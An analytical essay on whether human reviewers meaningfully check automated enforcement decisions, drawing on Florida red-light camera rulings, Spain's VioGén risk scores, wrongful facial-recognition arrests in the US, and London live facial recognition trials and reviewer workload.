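In Florida, the argument was over who had made the decision. Under a 2010 state law, the Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act, cities may use cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, but only an authorised enforcement officer may issue the citation. A city can appoint someone who is not a fully qualified police officer but has completed an approved course in traffic enforcement. The Act says it does not prohibit "a review of information" by the city's agent before the officer issues the citation. The cities of Hollywood, Aventura and Oldsmar hired the same agent, American Traffic Solutions, which supplied the cameras, sorted the images and arranged the paperwork.

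Under Hollywood's contract, the company made the "initial determination" that an image met the legal requirements and was good enough to prove a violation. Only images that passed went to an officer. When the officer accepted an image by clicking a button, the company's computer printed and mailed a notice. If the driver did not respond in one of the permitted ways, the company generated a citation with the officer's electronic signature.

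Eric Arem contested his citation, and in 2014 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld its dismissal in *City of Hollywood v. Arem*. *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* (2016), from Florida's Second District Court of Appeal, sets out the reasoning at length. The *Arem* court reasoned that, "for all practical purposes", the company decided who faced prosecution, because it controlled what the officer saw. The officer "merely acquiesces" in the company's decision, the court said, and never sees the citation. It concluded that Hollywood had therefore delegated a police power to a business. In a one-paragraph order, *City of Hollywood vs. Eric Arem* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

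Luis Torres Jimenez received a citation in Aventura for turning right on red where signs forbade it, and he did not dispute that he had done so. But if the wrong person had decided to cite him, the citation would be invalid whether or not he was guilty. The county court considered itself bound by *Arem* and dismissed the case. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reinstated the citation in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), even though an Aventura officer had clicked "accept" just as the officer in Hollywood had done.

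They relied on four conditions, all of which they found in Aventura's programme:

- The contract, the city's guidelines and actual practice confined the company so tightly that its sorting was essentially clerical.
- The company automatically passed all close calls to the police.
- A police officer decided whether there was probable cause, the factual basis that US law requires for an arrest and that Florida's courts also required for these citations, and whether to issue a citation.
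- An identified officer, responsible for the decision, gave the images a full professional review and did not merely go along with the company.

Each month the company put about 5,000 images into a "working" database for the police and about 3,000 into another that officers did not review for citations. The sergeant in charge testified that the city would be overwhelmed if it had to look at them all, but the sergeant periodically reviewed the company's reasons for holding images back. The company held some back because the camera had misfired or the number plate was illegible, and its staff judged others by written rules. Under the main rule, they checked whether the car's front tyres were still behind a line when the light was red. The company had suggested four lines, and the city chose the painted stop line. If the tyres were touching it, the image went to the police. The company trained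 its staff with the slogan "when in doubt, send it out".

The court treated a question like "is the light red?" as clerical because it has a plain answer. That is mostly right, but the evidence in *Trinh* shows that such questions can still require judgement. Oldsmar's rule on emergency vehicles listed police, fire and ambulance. When a lawyer asked whether it covered a sheriff's car, the company's manager said she would include one. Her answer was sensible, but it didn't come from the city.

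The officer's role mattered more to the result. Jeanette Castro, who issued Jimenez's citation, had worked in the police for thirteen years. She took the court through the video and explained that she was persuaded because the light had been red for 5.7 seconds and the car turned despite a sign prohibiting it. The trial court found that Aventura's officers approved only 65 to 70 percent of the images they reviewed. That rate shows that officers were free to refuse and often did, although it doesn't show that they rejected the right images.

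If that rate held for all 5,000 images, officers rejected between 1,500 and 1,750 a month, while the company held back about 3,000 on its own. The company therefore spared more potential defendants than the police did. Judge Wells, concurring in the result, argued that Jimenez had no cause to complain about this, because someone caught speeding cannot object that other speeders got away.

Her argument works for a filter that can only let people off, but it is weaker if the company also controls evidence that might help the driver. Suppose the officer received a still photograph of a car crossing on red but not the video of a flagman waving it through. The officer might review the photograph carefully and still issue a bad citation, because someone else had decided what the officer would see. The court in *Arem* was right to worry about control over information, even if its objection to sorting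 as such went too far.

### Was *Arem* about the officer or the screening?

The Third District in *Jimenez* accepted *Arem* but thought its facts were very different. Hollywood's contract had given the company broad discretion, the *Arem* opinion discussed no city guidelines, and the officer had merely acquiesced. Aventura had used the same broad contract wording but replaced it in July 2010, soon after the state law took effect.

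Three months after *Jimenez*, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal decided *Trinh* and did not think the difference could be explained so neatly. It noted that the judges in *Arem* had apparently not heard a company witness explain the sorting. Their remark about acquiescence might have been a description of the contract rather than a finding that the officer hadn't looked at the images properly. On that reading, *Arem* barred a company from screening images for an officer at all, however diligent the officer was. The Second District disagreed with that rule. In Oldsmar, officers found no probable cause in about half the cases the company queued for them, and they could also open the ones it had set aside.

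The disagreement matters beyond traffic cameras. If prior screening is itself the fault, a careful reviewer cannot cure it, and almost every public-order system would be open to legal challenge, because software nearly always chooses what the reviewer sees. If the fault is that the officer goes along with the screening, a court has to examine what the officer does. *Jimenez* and *Trinh* take this second approach, which seems better when the reviewer can see the relevant evidence.

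In May 2018 the Florida Supreme Court upheld *Jimenez* on narrower grounds than the appeal court's four conditions might suggest. Jimenez had dropped his unlawful delegation argument and now argued that the word "review" in the Act allowed the company only to check that images were complete and usable. The court held that an agent may review images for any purpose "short of making the probable cause determination". An early version of the bill would have let a contractor's technician sign the statement on which a citation rested, but the enacted law left the final decision with a trained officer. WUSF (2018), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that similar disputes had come up elsewhere in the state. The court approved *Trinh* and disapproved *Arem* to the extent that *Arem* was inconsistent with its ruling.

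The ruling allows Florida cities to use a contractor to sort images under written guidelines if a trained officer then decides. It does not turn the "full, professional review" in the appeal court's fourth condition into a general test. The Florida Supreme Court repeated the finding that Aventura's officers were not a rubber stamp, but only as background. A city whose officers accepted every image after a one-second look could therefore argue that a trained officer had still made the decision. The driver would have to respond that someone who barely looks at the evidence has not determined whether there is probable cause, an argument the ruling neither endorses nor rules out.

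Jimenez also complained that a machine had printed and mailed his citation without the officer seeing it again. The appeal court rejected this, remarking that by his logic officers would have to stick on the stamps. Castro and Celantano each pressed a key, and a computer produced a document that they didn't read. But Castro had already reached the conclusion that her document recorded. An official doesn't need to supervise each step when software only carries out a decision, as it did for Castro. But if the software adds something the official never considered, such as a waiver of interest, the official's click is not good evidence that they decided to include it.

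Live facial recognition would satisfy the Florida appeal court's conditions less easily. A city can write down what it means for a tyre to be behind a line, and its staff can check whether the contractor followed that rule. A police force sets a threshold but does not write the rules the software uses to score how similar two faces are, so the sorting is harder to describe as clerical work under the force's instructions. The software also does not pass every close call to an officer, because a face that scores just under the threshold produces no alert. The case for lawful authority must therefore rest mainly on the officers who decide whom to stop.

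### Spanish police and the 95 percent figure

An official with clear legal authority may still rarely use it. Spain's VioGén system, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), the order for the latest version, reports more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women.

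AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how an assessment works. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each item as present or absent. The version in use before 2019 had 39 items, including weapons, jealousy, pregnancy and financial dependence. The software gives more weight to items that research has linked to repeat violence and calculates a score, which sets the level of protection. At the lowest levels, the police occasionally check on the woman discreetly. At the highest, they may guard her house, give her an alarm button or track the man's movements. Prosecutors and judges also receive the score.

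Officially, the police officer decides. The interior ministry's manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the assessment as meant to help the professional make decisions. An officer who thinks the score is too low can raise it by hand. Yet critics and journalists regularly report that officers keep the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, concludes from this figure that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

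The 95 percent figure does not justify that conclusion. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a study from 2014, before the protocol changes of 2019 and 2025, so it should not be used as a measure of what Spanish officers do now. Even for 2014, it shows how often officers kept the score but not why. They might have agreed with it, trusted it without thinking, or worried about what would happen to them if they changed it and were wrong. The 5 percent of scores they changed is also not negligible. If that rate had held over all 7.1 million assessments, officers would have changed about 350,000 scores.

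Florida's officers rejected far more, between a third and a half of what they saw, but their task was easier because they could watch the car cross the line. The Spanish officer has to disagree with a forecast, and nothing available that day can prove either of them right. An officer in Aventura who declines to issue a citation closes the matter, whereas a Spanish officer who raises a score commits colleagues to patrols and other protection that the police have limited capacity to provide. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* investigation, notes that the system was partly meant to help police with limited resources concentrate on the most urgent cases. An officer can have written permission to raise scores and still feel pressure not to do it often.

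Officers have also moved a rating down. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts the case of a woman who reported her husband and asked the Civil Guard for a protection order. The software rated her risk as low. The officers made no further enquiries and recorded it as "not appreciated", the level below. In 2020 Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for the inadequate protection she received. The officers had the authority to depart from the software's rating, or at least acted as if they did, and they used it badly.

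The ministry has since abolished the "not appreciated" level in its new model, which is based on the 2025 protocol, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. An officer can no longer move a woman below "low", but this change doesn't by itself prevent an officer from reducing a higher rating. The 2019 revision had already shifted part of the work of raising scores from officers to software by adding a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which could increase the first score automatically. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of women rated at high risk almost doubled after that revision. This suggests many earlier scores were too low by the ministry's later standard, even though officers were supposed to be able to correct them.

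### Whether officers should be free to overrule

Some restrictions on overruling the tool have a reasonable defence. Officers vary in experience, temperament and prejudice, so two women with the same history might receive different protection depending on which officer handled the case. López Ossorio told ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, that the tool significantly reduces biases from professionals' subjectivity. He also said that experienced users tend to trust its results, and that he wants both the tool and the professional involved. On this view, a high rate of agreement between officers and the tool could be a sign that the system is working.

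There is some evidence that VioGén's scores are informative. In a 2017 study, López Ossorio's team measured its performance at between 0.658 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure comes from the people who run the system, and the Spanish government has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit. More importantly, the team compared the scores with what happened later, not with officers' own judgement. A score can be useful on average and still be worse than a score that an officer may change. To defend a limit on overruling, the police would need evidence that officers' changes tend to make the assessments worse.

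The case of the woman whose risk the Civil Guard reduced to "not appreciated" supports a limit of this kind, since her officers had learned nothing that the software lacked. Another Spanish case is evidence against one. In February 2018 a psychologist named Itziar P. went to a police station in Castellón with recordings of her husband's threats, including one that they would all end up dead. By her account, he had also slapped their older daughter. VioGén rated the risk as low. A judge refused her request to stop him from seeing the children, partly because of that estimate, and seven months later he killed both girls. Her lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that the forms did not yet take proper account of danger to children. A consistent tool makes the same mistake in every case that its form doesn't cover. An officer or judge who hears such a recording needs the authority to act on it, though in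 this case neither used whatever authority they had.

These cases suggest letting officers depart from the score, within limits set by what they know. An officer who has learned something that the form leaves out should be free to change the result. An officer who only has a different hunch has a weaker case for changing it, particularly if the change removes protection. A force could enforce this distinction by asking for written reasons, but if officers can accept a score with one click and must write a paragraph to reject it, agreeing becomes the easy option for anyone with a queue of cases. Asking for a brief reason either way would be fairer, though it would take more time.

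A force could also allow changes in only one direction. With VioGén, officers could raise scores but not lower them. This protects women from careless reductions, but it can harm the man, whose movements the police may track because of the score. Even if he could show that the software had counted someone else's violence as his, the officer could not correct the score. If a UK force used such a rule, it would be hard to call the officer's involvement in a severe outcome meaningful under the ICO's criteria, because the officer could make the outcome harsher but not milder. With a face match, the safer direction is the reverse, so it should be easier for an officer to reject an alert than to stop someone the system has not flagged.

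Some public bodies appear to have gone further and left staff little room to override the system in either direction. Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament, argues in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools in aged care and disability support give people little capacity to override automatic decisions. She is campaigning to change the law, and her statement is not an independent assessment of those tools. Robodebt was an automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023. In September 2026 she introduced a bill to set binding rules for automated decisions in government, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

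If a legislature decides after open debate that officials may not depart from a score, it has changed the power itself, so an official who follows the score is not fettering a discretion. A police manager who emails the same instruction has no authority to change the power. Where the statute still gives the officer a discretion, the instruction may make each resulting decision unlawful, even if the manager is right that officers are biased. It also undermines the usual defence of the system, that an officer makes the final decision, because the officer has been told what to decide.

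Florida's arrangement is a better way to get consistency. Aventura imposed strict written rules on the people who sorted the images and left the decision to an officer who could reject any image. A police force could do the same by setting the criteria for an alert centrally, so that every passer-by faces the same test, while leaving each officer free to reject the match. Officers would still differ in how often they rejected matches, but a rejection could only spare someone a stop. No officer could stop a person because of a match without first accepting it as his or her own decision.

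## Understanding: whether the reviewer can recognise an error

An officer who is free to reject a face match still has to notice that it is wrong, which is harder with faces than with most other evidence. A clerk checking a speeding notice might see that the number plate in the photograph differs from the one on the form. An officer checking a mistaken face match sees two people who look alike, because the software picked them for their resemblance, and the pictures may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

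To recognise an error, an officer therefore needs both good eyesight and information that doesn't come from the face. In two American lawsuits filed in 2026, the plaintiffs allege that detectives lacked such information or ignored it. An older study of live facial recognition in London counted how many of the software's mistakes officers caught.

### Why a wrong match looks right

A retrospective face search starts from a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, and returns a list of the most similar faces in the database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after such a search, describes why errors are hard to recognise. At most one person on the list can be the culprit. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, but they may still look very much like him.

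Large databases make this worse. FACES, a database open to police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that a stranger's picture scores above some high mark once in a million comparisons. A search of 38.5 million images would then turn up about 38 strangers above that mark, though a real database holds several pictures of some people. Even if the culprit also scored above it, only about one candidate in 39 would be the right one. Whatever the rate, doubling the number of strangers in the database doubles the expected number of lookalikes.

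A similarity score doesn't solve the problem. In Dillon's case, the investigator's notes record that a sergeant at another agency had reported "a 93% match on facial features". That score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit. To work out that probability, the investigator would have needed to know how many strangers would score as high and how likely it was that the culprit was in the database. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or what the others scored. If the runner-up had scored 92, the investigator would have had an obvious reason to hesitate.

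A poor probe image harms the human check as much as the search, because the details that would distinguish two similar men, such as a scar, are among the first to disappear. According to the complaint, an officer used a mobile phone to photograph a screen showing security footage, and Dillon's lawyers believe the search used those photographs, not the video. The face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

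According to the complaint, professional facial examiners have an average error rate of about 30 percent in simulated versions of this task. Error rates depend heavily on how similar the test faces are, so the figure can't be applied directly to a detective with a blurred photograph. But it is evidence against the assumption that a trained person can tell whether two faces match by looking harder.

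### A line-up built around a lookalike

The crime that led to the search took place in November 2023, when a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. After the search produced Dillon's name, the investigator arranged a photo line-up. In January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of other people, known as fillers. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure.

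The police now had a face match and a witness, but Dillon's lawyers argue that these were really one piece of evidence. Officers choose line-up fillers who resemble the suspect, and the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. The fillers therefore looked like somebody who looked like the culprit, and Dillon was probably the closest of the six to the face the manager remembered. Even a witness with an excellent memory could pick an innocent man in such a line-up.

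A line-up is much weaker evidence when software has picked out the suspect because he looks like the culprit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80 percent of the time when he is in the line-up. If the police had instead included an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, and she guessed among six people, she would pick him about 17 percent of the time. Her choice would be nearly five times as likely if the suspect were guilty as if he were innocent, which makes it useful evidence. Now suppose the innocent man is a lookalike whom she would pick 60 percent of the time. Her choice is then only 1.3 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it adds almost nothing to the software's match.

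A witness who rejects all six photographs is much more informative. If the manager had said that none of them was the man, despite Dillon's resemblance to him, the investigator should have taken the match much less seriously. A line-up after a face search can therefore expose a false match, but it is a poor way to confirm a correct one.

Dillon's lawyers count fifteen known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs, so a second person's agreement failed to protect at least eight innocent people. These cases do not give an error rate for line-ups, because there is usually no arrest to count when a witness rejects the lookalike.

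The lawyers also object to the line-up, less convincingly, on the grounds that the manager was busy and did not see the man's dealings with the girl. The manager only had to recognise him, and she told police that she had seen him in the restaurant several times before. That would normally make her a better witness than someone who had glimpsed him once. However, her account of those earlier visits was also the best reason to doubt her choice.

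### Evidence outside the photographs

The manager had called the man a "regular customer", but Dillon lived at the other end of the state. Anyone could have noticed this mismatch without comparing faces or understanding how the software worked.

Dillon alleges that the investigator had other reasons for doubt. The investigator phoned him on the day the search result arrived, and Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By his account, the investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. The investigator later requested a search of number plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. According to the complaint, when he applied for a warrant he did not mention the call, the camera search, that the suspect was a regular or how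 far away Dillon lived.

The distance from Fort Myers is stronger evidence of Dillon's innocence than his denial or the plate search. Guilty people also deny things, and the plate search proves little unless the cameras covered most of the roads into the county. Dillon could also have travelled in someone else's car. Still, given all these facts, somebody should have found out where he had been that evening. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day. By then deputies had arrested him at home in front of his wife, and he had spent a night in jail.

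Dillon's lawyers attribute the error partly to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The facts they allege would fit that description, but they would also fit a failing older than face recognition, in which detectives settle on a suspect and discount contrary evidence. In the complaint, the lawyers also accuse the investigator of deliberately or recklessly leaving evidence out of the warrant application. If he understood that the evidence pointed away from Dillon and hid it, better information about face matching would not have helped. The case is pending, and the Jacksonville Beach police have said publicly only that prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant.

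The investigator also received the result in an email from a sergeant rather than directly from the software. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the social psychologist's own experiments, in which advice from human experts swayed people's decisions more than advice from algorithms did. If that holds for the police, a score passed on by a colleague may be harder to doubt than the same score read directly from the software. The investigator could reasonably have assumed that the sergeant had already checked the result, while the sergeant could have assumed that the investigator would.

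The department's written policy did little to prevent such a misunderstanding. It described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination", but the lawyers complain that it did not explain how to make that determination. An officer who put the software's candidate in a line-up and got a positive identification could sincerely believe that he had followed the policy.

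### One lead in Fargo and West Fargo

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Her case is unusual because two police departments had the same face match and responded to it differently.

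The police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search with Clearview AI, a company that has billions of photographs collected from the internet. The image they searched with came from a fake identity card that a suspect had used. The software returned Lipps as a possible match, and West Fargo passed the result to Fargo. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, by Sottile for CNN, reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted surveillance pictures of the person committing the fraud.

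That assumption changed what the match meant. A search of the surveillance footage might have suggested who was in the bank, but a search of the card could only suggest whose face was on it, and fraudsters can use cards with other people's faces on them. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* quotes Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, making this point when he explained the error. The software could have matched the card to the right woman and still led the police to someone who had nothing to do with the crime. An officer could not discover this by comparing the two faces, because the mistake lay in where the first picture had come from.

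West Fargo's police told CNN that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own fraud case. Radio station KSJB, citing records obtained by the broadcaster WDAY, reports that the department considered the AI identification insufficient on its own. Fargo's detective sought a nationwide arrest warrant. The two departments were investigating separate incidents and may have had different evidence, but the difference in their responses suggests that an ordinary investigator could recognise the weakness of the lead at the time. West Fargo's officers had also run the search themselves, so they knew which picture they had used, an advantage that didn't depend on skill or training.

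Lipps sued Fargo and the detective in September 2026. She alleges that the woman in the bank's footage had different features, build and tattoos. If she is right, comparing her photograph with the footage could have revealed the error. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* also reports her claim that no witness from the banks had identified her and that no records placed her in North Dakota. Before Fargo's police had interviewed her, her lawyer found bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

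The city disputes her account of the investigation. It says its investigators used other methods alongside face recognition, and it denies that the detective presented her as positively identified, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. It admits that the department had no formal written policy on the technology and gave its officers no in-house training. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* reported on 2 December 2026 that the city's lawyers wanted the case dismissed permanently.

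Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that Zibolski called the episode "a big training issue". Training would probably have helped, but a simpler remedy for the misunderstanding he described was a line at the top of West Fargo's report stating that the picture came from a fake identity card and that nobody had searched the surveillance images.

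Fargo has since adopted a policy, Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), under which a search result is only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Jacksonville Beach had almost the same sentence in its policy more than a year before its officers began investigating Dillon. If Dillon's account is accurate, an officer can work under such a policy and still treat a match as proof, so Fargo will also need its officers to know what to do with a lead.

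### Forty-two alerts in London

The American cases can't show how often reviewers succeed, because they came to light only when review failed. Measuring that requires counting every alert, including those that officers rejected. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, counted them in six trials of live facial recognition, starting in June 2018. They watched officers in the control rooms decide which alerts to believe, and they followed the results on the street.

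The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers judged 16 not credible and accepted the other 26. Four of the people they wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, checked their identities, and found that the software had been wrong about 14 and right about eight.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what the officers contributed. Excluding the four people who got away, there were 38 alerts. If all 16 of the officers' rejections were sound, 30 of those alerts were false and the officers caught slightly more than half of them, sparing 16 people a mistaken stop. On the same assumption, if they had acted on every alert, 21 percent of the stops (8 of 38) would have been correct. With their review, 36 percent were correct (8 of 22), so most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones.

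The estimate assumes that none of the people the officers rejected were on the watchlist. Nobody could check this, because the officers did not stop those people. If five of the 16 rejections were mistaken, 13 of the 38 alerts (34 percent) were correct before review, and the officers raised that share only slightly. If six were mistaken, the share before review was 37 percent, and the officers did no better than someone discarding alerts at random. It seems unlikely that they were wrong so often about faces they had decided didn't match, but the trial data can't rule it out.

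Fussey and Murray criticised the officers for judging alerts inconsistently and for a "presumption to intervene". Given that presumption, the 14 mistaken stops may not all have had the same cause. Some officers may have wrongly thought the faces matched, while others may have known the pictures were not enough and made the passer-by settle the question by asking for identification. Better training in comparing faces would help only the first group.

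Some stops went wrong even though the face match was correct. The police had assembled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. Officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for less serious ones. An officer who was excellent at recognising faces would have been even more confident in making such a stop.

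### When false alerts become rare

The figures from the London trials are too old to show how the Metropolitan Police's system performs now. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from its deployments in the year to September 2025. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* adds that there were ten false alerts from more than three million faces, and that none led to an arrest. If every arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of the alerts were false. The force's later *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a count of 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces.

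The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. That figure is useful for judging how often the system wrongly flags passers-by, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are correct. That share depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software.

In the British Transport Police's six-month trial at London railway stations, the rate of false alerts per face scanned was low, but every alert was false. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. Per face, this was slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's record, at which a crowd of that size would produce one or two false alerts. An officer who had heard that the technology made a mistake only once in several hundred thousand faces might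 have trusted that alert completely, but it was more relevant that the system had not yet found anybody on the watchlist. One alert is far too few to measure reliability, and the two forces may have used different settings and watchlists. Even so, an officer at a railway station should not trust an alert because of results from a high street in Croydon.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends partly on what share of the people passing the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times, which is not strong evidence of a problem, but if a fifth were, it would happen less than once in 10,000. The watchlist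 matters too, because black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on a list that includes many black men. A reviewer who knows only that the system is accurate overall has no reason to take extra care with the faces it confuses most often.

As false alerts become rarer, officers get less practice at spotting them. With ten false alerts a year across the force, many officers will never see one. An officer who confirms everything without looking would be right about 99 times in 100 and would learn little from experience. The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police log for 2026 produced 33 alerts, none of them false, so they don't show whether the officers would have caught a false one. To test that, a force would have to mix known errors in with the real alerts.

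Experiments give some reason to expect attention to slip. Spatola found that people came to rely more heavily on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think the question through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had learned to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He describes these results in an opinion article, without sample sizes or error rates, and he did not test police officers, so the results can't show how many false matches an officer in London would miss. But a face alert is close to the direct answers he describes, since the officer sees a name and a picture and has to say yes or no.

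Spatola warns against expecting too much from explaining the system's reasoning to the reviewer. He cites work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only in some conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task without it. An officer with a passer-by walking away from him will not study a technical account of facial templates. But he might spend a second or two looking at the next most similar person on the watchlist, and if that face also looks right, he has reason to doubt the match.

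An officer who accepts a random alert from today's system in London is far more likely to be right than the officers whom Fussey and Murray watched, because the system is more accurate. But the software's accuracy does not show that the officer can recognise an error. A force might cite a year without wrongful arrests as proof that its reviewers understand what they are doing, when the system had given them almost no errors to correct.

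### What the reviewer needs to know

Some of the missing information concerns the search. Before acting on a match, a detective should know where the probe image came from, how good it was, how large the database was, and which other people the software returned. The source of the probe image was decisive in Lipps's case, and all of these details may have been decisive in Dillon's. Whoever runs the search already has most of this information, so passing it on takes little effort. A detective who receives only a name and a percentage lacks the details needed to question the match.

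The reviewer also needs evidence that does not depend on facial resemblance, such as a work record, a bank transaction or a payment account. An innocent lookalike has no particular reason to have the same ones as the culprit. A line-up does not provide such evidence, because the witness is judging the same resemblance again. In Dillon's case, the man in the footage had apparently ordered his food in advance, so McDonald's may have had his name and payment method. Dillon's lawyers believe nobody asked the company for them.

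An officer on the street needs less information, but it is harder to get. He needs to know why the person is on the watchlist and whether that reason still applies. He has little time to find out, so someone else has to do that work before the cameras go on. He also needs to know how often alerts have been right in similar deployments, and whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

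Training can correct mistaken beliefs about the evidence. An officer can learn in an afternoon that 93 percent is not a probability, that a face search may return only innocent people, and that a witness who picks the software's candidate adds very little. Officers can also learn to look first for evidence that would rule the person out. Dillon's lawyers allege that Jacksonville Beach taught its officers none of this, and Fargo admits that it had no in-house training, so training would probably help a good deal.

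Training can't help an officer see a scar that a blurred photograph didn't record, and it can't make two men who look alike look different. An officer also can't learn from training that a court dealt with an offence last month if the watchlist still shows it as outstanding. A single course is unlikely to keep someone alert through hundreds of correct matches in a row. For errors like these, a force has to change what reaches the officer, by rejecting poor images before the search, updating the list or requiring evidence from another source.

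Which of these a force can fairly expect depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has. An officer beside a van may have a few seconds and two pictures. The investigator in Jacksonville Beach had more than seven months between the search result and the warrant request, and by Dillon's account he made no further enquiries in the last six of them. A detective in that position can hardly excuse the mistake by saying that the faces looked the same, because he had time to find out where the man had been.

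## Power to intervene: whether a refusal takes effect in time

The investigator in Jacksonville Beach had months to stop a mistaken arrest. Someone who checks a school's cameras for guns may have a minute, and pressing "cancel" in time doesn't by itself stop a police car. A reviewer's power to intervene depends heavily on the people who act next.

### From the alert to the remedy

For a refusal to prevent harm, or at least limit it, several things have to go right in turn:

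- The alert reaches the reviewer while there is still something to prevent. This fails if a clerk sees a traffic penalty only after a complaint.
- The reviewer has time to judge it. This fails if alerts arrive faster than anyone can examine them, or if the person in the picture is walking away.
- The refusal reaches everyone who may act on the alert. This fails if someone forwards the alert to a colleague who never receives the correction.
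- Those people obey the refusal. Officers may press on because they trust the machine more than the reviewer, or because they have already begun a confrontation and don't want to back down.
- Somebody can undo what has already begun. An officer can remove handcuffs in seconds, but nobody can take back a shot.

A safeguard can be weak even when every stage works fairly well. Suppose that delivery, judgement, communication and obedience each succeed 95 percent of the time, independently. All four would succeed only about 81 percent of the time, so nearly one false alert in five would lead to action against somebody.

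### How many alerts one person can check

Careful review becomes impossible when alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes 90 seconds, enough to open the image, watch the footage before and after it, find out where the camera is and record a decision. One reviewer can then check 40 alerts an hour, and two can check 80. The hourly limit is the number of reviewers multiplied by 3,600, divided by the seconds each check takes.

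At 60 alerts an hour, a lone reviewer must either cut each check from 90 seconds to 60 or let 20 alerts pile up every hour. If they pile up, 60 alerts would be waiting after a three-hour event, and the last would wait an hour and a half.

Delays start well below the limit because alerts arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes the same time, the average wait before a check begins is ρs / [2(1 − ρ)], where s is the length of a check and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on checks.

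| Alerts per hour | Share of one reviewer's time | Average wait before a 90-second check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 60 | 150% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

If a reviewer receives 36 alerts an hour and spends 90 seconds on each, the average alert waits nearly seven minutes. A manager might still think the staffing adequate, because the reviewer has six free minutes in every hour. The wait hardly matters for a speeding notice, but it is far too long for a suspected gun. Cutting each check to 60 seconds reduces the average wait to 45 seconds. Hurrying therefore brings a large and visible benefit, while the errors it causes may not come to light for months.

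More staff can shorten a queue of alerts, but they can't extend the time available before a passer-by reaches the officers. If officers stand 30 metres beyond a camera and a man walks at 1.5 metres a second, they have 20 seconds to assess the match before he reaches them. Reviewers in Victoria received only three alerts in five hours, but they may still have had to decide very quickly.

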